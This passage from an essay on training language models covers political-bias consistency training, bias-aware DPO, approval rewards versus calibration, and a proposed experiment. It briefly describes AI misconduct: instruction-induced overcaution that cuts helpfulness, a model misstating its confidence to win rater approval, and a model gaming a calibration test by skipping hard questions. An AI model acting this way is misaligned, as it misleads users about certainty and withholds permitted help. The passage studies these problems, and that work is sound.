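Developers can also train against political bias without asking any political camp to approve the answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how models treat 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Its 1,000 pairs of prompts asked each model to describe every subject as good, as bad, as right or as wrong, with five wordings of each request.

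An AI judge compared the framing of the two answers in each pair (Sentiment Consistency) and separately marked each answer as helpful, partly helpful or unhelpful (Helpfulness Consistency). The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is misleading, since the score is an average and doesn't compare the sides. If the three marks count as 1, 0.5 and 0, a model scores 75% whether it always helps the left fully and the right partly, or gives each side full help half the time and partial help otherwise.

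The team trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half of them asked for praise or criticism of a political position, and the team rewarded the model for answering directly. The other half asked the model to "tell me about" a controversial topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. Gemini then judged where Qwen's answer fell between the two.

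On these topics, the reward is a balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score. A balanced, helpful answer gets 4 × 3 = 12 points, a slightly slanted but helpful one gets 2 × 3 = 6, and a balanced but noncommittal one gets 4 × 1 = 4. The vague reply about crime in the earlier example, which won broad approval by saying very little, would score low. Developers could multiply a consensus score by a helpfulness score in the same way.

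| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness | Position on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | +3.0 |

The even-handedness column uses Anthropic's public set of paired requests, whose wording differs a lot from the training prompts. The scores in the last column come from asking each model to choose between policies. On this scale, simulated versions of Joe Biden and Mitt Romney score −9.4 and +9.5.

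Treating requests alike is evidently different from holding middle-of-the-road views. After training, Qwen was 98% even-handed but still on the Democratic side of the policy scale. Of the five models, Grok 4.3 was nearest the middle of that scale and by far the least even-handed.

Phan and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its chat product. Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The instructions seem to have made the model more balanced by making it more cautious, whereas the training improved both scores.

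The trained model kept its lead when the team switched between four AI judges, although its Sentiment Consistency dropped to 45.2% with the harshest judge. This is good evidence that the training achieved its aim. Whether that aim is right depends on the pairs. Some are obvious counterparts, but others are not, such as empathy and logic or Whole Foods and Cracker Barrel, and a model may treat those differently for reasons that aren't political. The main results also include no test of factual accuracy. When one camp is wrong on a question, an answer halfway between two slanted ones may be less accurate than one of them.

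### Subtracting a known bias

Another approach keeps the raters and corrects for their bias. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a language model on raters' choices without a separate reward model. They add a term for each rater's liking for some feature of an answer, such as length:

$$P_k(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r_A-r_B+\theta_k(\delta_A-\delta_B)\right)}}$$

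Here $r$ is the quality of an answer, $\delta$ is 1 if it has the feature and 0 if not, and $\theta_k$ is rater $k$'s bias towards the feature. If two answers are equally good but only one has the feature, a rater with a bias of 1 picks that one 73 times in 100. Ordinary DPO treats those wins as evidence of quality. The new method can assign them to the bias, a separate number that training leaves out of the language model.

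The raters' choices alone don't determine how much of their preference for a feature is bias and how much reflects real quality. Raters with biases of 1.5 and 0.5 would make the same choices if their biases were 1 and 0 and the feature added half a point of real quality. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the data determine the differences between raters' biases, provided the raters' comparisons overlap enough, but not an offset common to all the raters, which is again the problem of shared error. Developers have to set the offset themselves, either by keeping the feature as common as it was before training or by choosing a target frequency.

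To test the method on a known bias, the team added signatures to answers, using first names that suggest a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters in three equal classes voted. All three classes favoured women's names, while one class leaned against the names that the other two favoured on race. The table gives the chance that a small Qwen model signed with each kind of name:

| Training | Woman's name | Name associated with Black Americans |
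|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| DPO | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| BA-DPO, one bias term for all raters | 54.9% | 60.8% |
| Group-DRO | 92.7% | 94.1% |
| EM-DPO with MinMax-DPO | 92.3% | 70.2% |

Across two models, BA-DPO removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO caused. Group-DRO, which gives extra weight to groups that the model serves badly, removed only 4–18%. Ferrara and colleagues explain that a bias shared by every group does not create disagreement between groups.

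The method in the last row is the most interesting for consensus. It tries to discover types of rater, trains a model for each and combines the models to protect the worst-off type. It removed about 9% of the bias that all the classes shared and 61% of the bias that divided them, much as the theory of shared and camp error would predict. The team attributes the 61% to averaging models with opposite biases. These results are only suggestive, because the margins of error were 24 and 33 points and the method had put nearly all the raters into one type.

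Results with real raters were more modest. On 30,847 judgements by 227 people, DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed 45–51% of the increase. Nobody knows the right amount to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better.

The method also needs someone to name the feature and a program that can detect it. Length is easy to detect, but political slant would require a classifier, which may have a slant of its own. When the team named only one of two planted biases, the other stayed in the model. Consensus scoring, by contrast, can pick up a feature that nobody thought to name, as long as the camps disagree about it.

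### Why approval doesn't reward calibration

Suppose raters approve of an answer 60% of the time when it makes a firm claim and 50% of the time when it hedges. A model trained to raise approval would then do best by always being firm, whether it is 55% or 99% sure. If hedged answers won approval 80% of the time instead, it would do best by always hedging, even about the boiling point of water. With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, perfect tuning would multiply the odds of the firm answer by 2.7 in the first case and those of the hedged answer by 7.4 in the second. If both camps approve at the same rates, every consensus rule covered here rewards the same style of answer regardless of how sure the model is.

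Raters who can check some claims improve matters a little. Suppose they approve of firm claims 70% of the time when the claims are right and 40% when they are wrong, and of hedged claims 50% of the time either way. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, raters approve of a firm claim with probability $0.4+0.3p$, which exceeds the 0.5 for hedging once $p$ is above one third. The model would learn to be firm even about some claims that are more likely false than true. Its confidence would carry some information, but the threshold for stating a claim firmly would depend on the raters' tastes.

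A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. Under such a rule, a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. The Brier score is a common example:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{stated probability} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Take a set of claims of which 70% are true:

| Stated probability | Calculation | Average Brier score |
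|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² | 0.30 |

The average score is $p(1-p)+(s-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of true claims and $s$ is the stated probability. The second term is the penalty for misstating one's confidence, so the honest figure, $s=p$, gives the lowest, and therefore best, average score.

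The Brier score also rewards a model for identifying which claims are doubtful. Suppose a second model states 95% confidence on half of these claims and 45% on the other half, and is right exactly that often in each half. It is right 70% of the time overall, and both models are perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.15 instead of 0.21. Developers should report calibration error next to the Brier score to show whether a model scores better because it is better calibrated or because it is better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

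Asking a model for a percentage tests only part of the problem, because most users never see one. A model might give a well-calibrated 70% when asked and still write "it is clear that" in its ordinary answers. Testers could show readers those ordinary answers, ask how confident the answers sound, and score the readers' estimates the same way. They should also count a refusal as a stated 50%, or a model could improve its score by skipping hard questions.

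Developers could subtract the Brier score from the approval reward during training, on questions with known answers. In the first example, where claims are 70% likely to be true, a firm answer would get an approval reward of 0.60 and an honest answer of 70% would get 0.50. If a firm answer counts as 100% confidence, their Brier scores are 0.30 and 0.21. The honest answer gets the higher total reward only if the Brier score has a weight above 1.1, so a small penalty would leave the model overconfident.

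### The missing experiment

A decisive test would train copies of one base model on the same ratings and use a simulated jury to score every new answer. One copy's reward would be the average score across all the jurors, in the same proportions as the rater pool. Another copy's reward would be a consensus score, such as the product of the camps' approval. The collective constitution experiment was similarly controlled, with only the constitution differing between models. But it used one random seed, and researchers would need at least three to tell a real effect from luck.

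The ratings are affordable. If 30 people rated each of 10,000 answers and each rating took a minute, the work would take 5,000 hours in total. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum that Huang and colleagues paid their raters, that would cost $77,500, not including the cost of recruiting people and training the models.

Using the same drift penalty for both rewards would make the comparison unfair, because the scores have different scales. Suppose 95% of camp A and 20% of camp B approve of answer X, while 70% of each camp approve of answer Y. In a pool that is 70% A, X scores 0.025 higher on the plain average, and Y scores 0.30 higher on the product. With $\beta$ at 0.1, perfect tuning multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by 1.3 for the average and by 20 for the product. The consensus model might then look better or worse just because its reward was optimised more strongly.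 The developers should adjust $\beta$ until both models have drifted equally far from the original, and compare them at several distances.

| Property | Test | Result that would favour consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 400 contested questions and 400 undisputed ones, with each required fact marked right, wrong or left out | Fewer errors without many more omissions |
| Equal treatment | Mirrored requests, judged blind by people from both camps | A smaller gap between the sides, with no loss of helpfulness |
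| Direction of errors | The contested questions, half of them awkward for each camp | Mistakes that favour each camp about equally |
| Approval | New raters from each camp who took no part in training | Higher approval in the less favourable camp |
| Calibration | 800 factual questions with stated confidence, plus readers' estimates of how sure the answers sound | A lower Brier score and a lower calibration error |

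Eight hundred questions should be enough to detect an average difference of 0.02 between the models' Brier scores in four tests out of five, if the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. The developers should settle all the scoring rules before training starts.

Developers should train a third copy of the model on the average rating, with each camp weighted equally. If it does as well as the consensus model, the benefit came from rebalancing the raters, and developers could get it without requiring raters to agree.
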